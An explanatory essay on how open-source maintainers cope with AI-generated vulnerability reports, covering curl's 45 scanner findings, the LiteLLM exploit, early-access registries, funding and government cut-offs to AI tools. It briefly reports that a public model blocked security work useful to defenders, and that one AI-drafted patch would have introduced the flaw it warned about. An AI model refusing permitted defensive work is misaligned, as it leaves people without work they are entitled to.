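The curl project responded by handling most reports in public. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity must post it openly on GitHub, and only more serious ones stay private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hoped that more people would help check reports and improve fixes, but conceded that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit these flaws. He added that curl can't simply ignore minor flaws, because if a project refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will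 assign one.

In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's new scanning service. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a free, voluntary service that sends a model's findings straight to maintainers, without the human review that Glasswing's reports usually receive. The service is meant for projects already keeping up with serious reports, which curl was hardly doing at the time. But Anthropic had recently found a serious flaw in curl, so Stenberg thought joining could be useful.

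On 5 November the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The model found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases but correctly called it a vulnerability in only five. Its accuracy might look like about 90 percent by Anthropic's own measure, while curl's maintainers would put it at 11 percent. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for a low-severity vulnerability, which explains some of the difference. Many findings also involved combinations of settings that real users were unlikely to choose.

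Stenberg considered the reports good but far too long, with bugs too readily described as security problems. On 18 November, 11 of the bugs still needed fixing. He welcomed the help but thought curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

Other maintainers have needed a rest. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all its security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026, following curl's example from earlier in the year. Most of the people who check and fix JavaScript flaws are unpaid volunteers, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026). No emergency occurred during the break, though the foundation still published a record 34 CVEs in September. Exhausted maintainers leaving for good would be a much bigger risk than a pause, although one break without an emergency doesn't prove that pauses are safe.

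### Thirty-six hours to an attack

Delays have become more dangerous because attackers can use the same AI tools. A flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, CVE-2026-42208, shows how little time users may have. An attacker could send database commands in place of an access key, and the database that held the AI providers' keys would run them.

LiteLLM learned of the flaw through its reward programme, released a corrected version and then published an advisory. Attackers were exploiting the flaw about 36 hours after the advisory was indexed. A firm that installed updates as they came out could have been safe before the advisory appeared, but one that read the advisory on a Friday and waited until Monday to update would still have been exposed when the attacks began.

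A model can use a published fix to work out how the old version fails. Whenever curl announces new CVEs, Stenberg sees researchers give the fixes to their models and search for related mistakes that the maintainers missed.

The usual rules for coordinated disclosure assume a slower pace. Finders normally wait 90 days before publishing a flaw. If a patch comes out sooner, they normally publish about 45 days after it, to give users time to install it. But an attacker may now need only the patch to exploit the flaw, and somebody else's model may find the flaw while the first finder is still waiting.

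### Giving some users the fix first

For the most severe flaws, LiteLLM first releases corrected versions through a private registry. It publishes the fix and the advisory after organisations with access to the registry have had time to update. LiteLLM announced this plan after the October compromise of its release pipeline, and the registry has since opened.

An attack within 36 hours helps explain the case for a head start. Without one, every user would have to try to install a fix before attackers exploited the flaw, starting from the moment the fix became public. Makers of Linux systems have long received early warning of some flaws for this reason.

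The risk falls on everyone outside the registry, who keep running a vulnerable version without knowing it while a growing number of customers have the corrected package. An attacker who gets one customer's copy can find the flaw by comparing it with the public version. Such a leak becomes more likely as the private group grows.

Early access is therefore easiest to defend when it covers only a few very serious flaws and lasts for a short, fixed period. It should also depend on how many people an organisation can protect, not on how much it pays. A volunteer who packages LiteLLM for thousands of others has a better claim than a company that runs a single gateway. LiteLLM limits the scheme to its most severe flaws and has promised to release every fix publicly eventually.

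curl moved in the opposite direction and made most of its reports public from the start. Its maintainers did so for minor flaws, where secrecy costs more work than it is worth, and they still keep serious ones private. The two policies are more compatible than they first appear.

### Should the finder supply a tested patch?

Aniszczyk and colleagues want finders to supply a description of the flaw, a proof of concept (code that triggers it), a proposed patch, and tests to stop the flaw from returning. "Fixes are more important than findings," they write. Even a patch that the maintainers don't use can save them hours by showing where the problem is. Finders often have access to expensive AI tools that maintainers lack, so they can draft a patch more cheaply.

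The CNCF gives similar advice but expects the patch to be less useful. It points out that maintainers know their code better and can direct a model to a better solution. Maintainers should therefore be responsible for the fix, and they are accountable for whatever they merge, even if a model wrote it.

curl's experience supports the CNCF's caution. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to study the report and write the fix. The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with code that would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. A busy maintainer who trusted the patch would have made curl less secure.

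A company that scans other people's code at scale should supply a working demonstration of each flaw, a patch and a test wherever it can. It has the model and the computing power, and the AI Cyber Challenge showed that machines can write many such patches. But these shouldn't be required for reporting a flaw. Someone who finds a critical flaw and can't fix it should still tell the maintainers.

### Who pays for the repairs

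AI companies have begun to contribute. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations and announces $35 million in credits for groups that help maintainers. The credits pay for the use of Claude, Anthropic's own model. They can help with scanning and drafting patches, but they can't pay a maintainer to take time off from another job to review the results.

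The CNCF asks companies for more than computing power, such as hiring professionals to check reports or letting their own experts spend working hours on open-source repairs. Patch the Planet comes closer to this. Trail of Bits, which came second in DARPA's challenge, runs the programme with OpenAI. Its engineers looked for flaws in LiteLLM's code, checked reports from independent researchers and proposed patches. LiteLLM still had to release the fixes, which it planned to do over three to four weeks.

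LiteLLM has paying customers, so it could arguably have paid for this work itself. Users of the free version benefit too, but a volunteer project with as many users and no income would have been a more obvious choice for outside support.

Companies that depend on open source can also pay for repairs through a supplier. Red Hat's Lightwell project had fixed 400 open-source vulnerabilities by October 2026, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026). Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, has opened the project's clearinghouse to all its customers. Their subscriptions can pay engineers' wages, unlike AI credits, but volunteers benefit only if the fixes also reach the original projects.

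An AI company that sends unchecked findings in bulk should pay for the time it takes to sort them, unless the maintainers have agreed to do the sorting themselves, as curl's did. AI companies choose how many reports to send and how carefully to check them first. Charging them for every repair would be unfair, because they didn't write the faulty code, and Stenberg accepts that somebody else would probably have found the same problems in curl. The companies that build the code into their products gain most from the repairs, and under the Cyber Resilience Act they will have to fix flaws in those products anyway.

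### When one company or government controls access

Anthropic restricts its strongest models because a tool that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. In August 2026 it let business customers scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5. Customers get a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Claude Fable 5, the public version, blocked security work that could help either defenders or attackers. Anthropic offers looser limits to security professionals it has vetted.

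These rules are reasonable, but they let one company decide which projects can use its best tools. The CNCF warned that some of its projects would not get access to restricted models, and advised maintainers to start with the models available to them.

Governments can also cut off access to AI models. In June 2026, a US export-control order barred foreigners, including people in allied countries, from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July, so defenders who relied on the models went without them for almost three weeks.

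A joint effort announced soon afterwards is meant to coordinate open-source repairs by combining duplicate reports, deciding which flaws are most urgent and helping to fix them. Members would receive confidential information before fixes became public. The Eclipse Foundation's *We All Depend on Open Source* welcomes the plan but objects to storing information about so many unpatched flaws in one place. It expects that place to be in the United States, within reach of the US government's national-security powers.

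The Eclipse Foundation, a European steward of open-source projects, proposes a network of organisations with shared rules and no single owner. It compares this to the International Telecommunication Union, under which countries license their own radio users but coordinate frequencies to prevent interference. It also wants a binding promise that no government order can cut anyone off from AI security tools.

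A network would be harder than a central list for one government to shut down or control, but every additional member would learn about secret flaws and could leak them. A central list makes duplicate reports easier to spot, which matters when maintainers receive the same report several times. The best compromise may be to share only enough information to recognise duplicates and leave the details with the affected project.

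The promise of equal access would be harder to keep, because a US company has to obey an export-control order whatever it has promised a foundation. Only an agreement between governments could remove that risk. Meanwhile, maintainers can keep backup tools that nobody can switch off remotely. The systems from DARPA's challenge are open source, and Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend considering open models that run on a project's own computers. Such models may find fewer flaws than the strongest commercial ones, but many projects already have more reports than they can handle.
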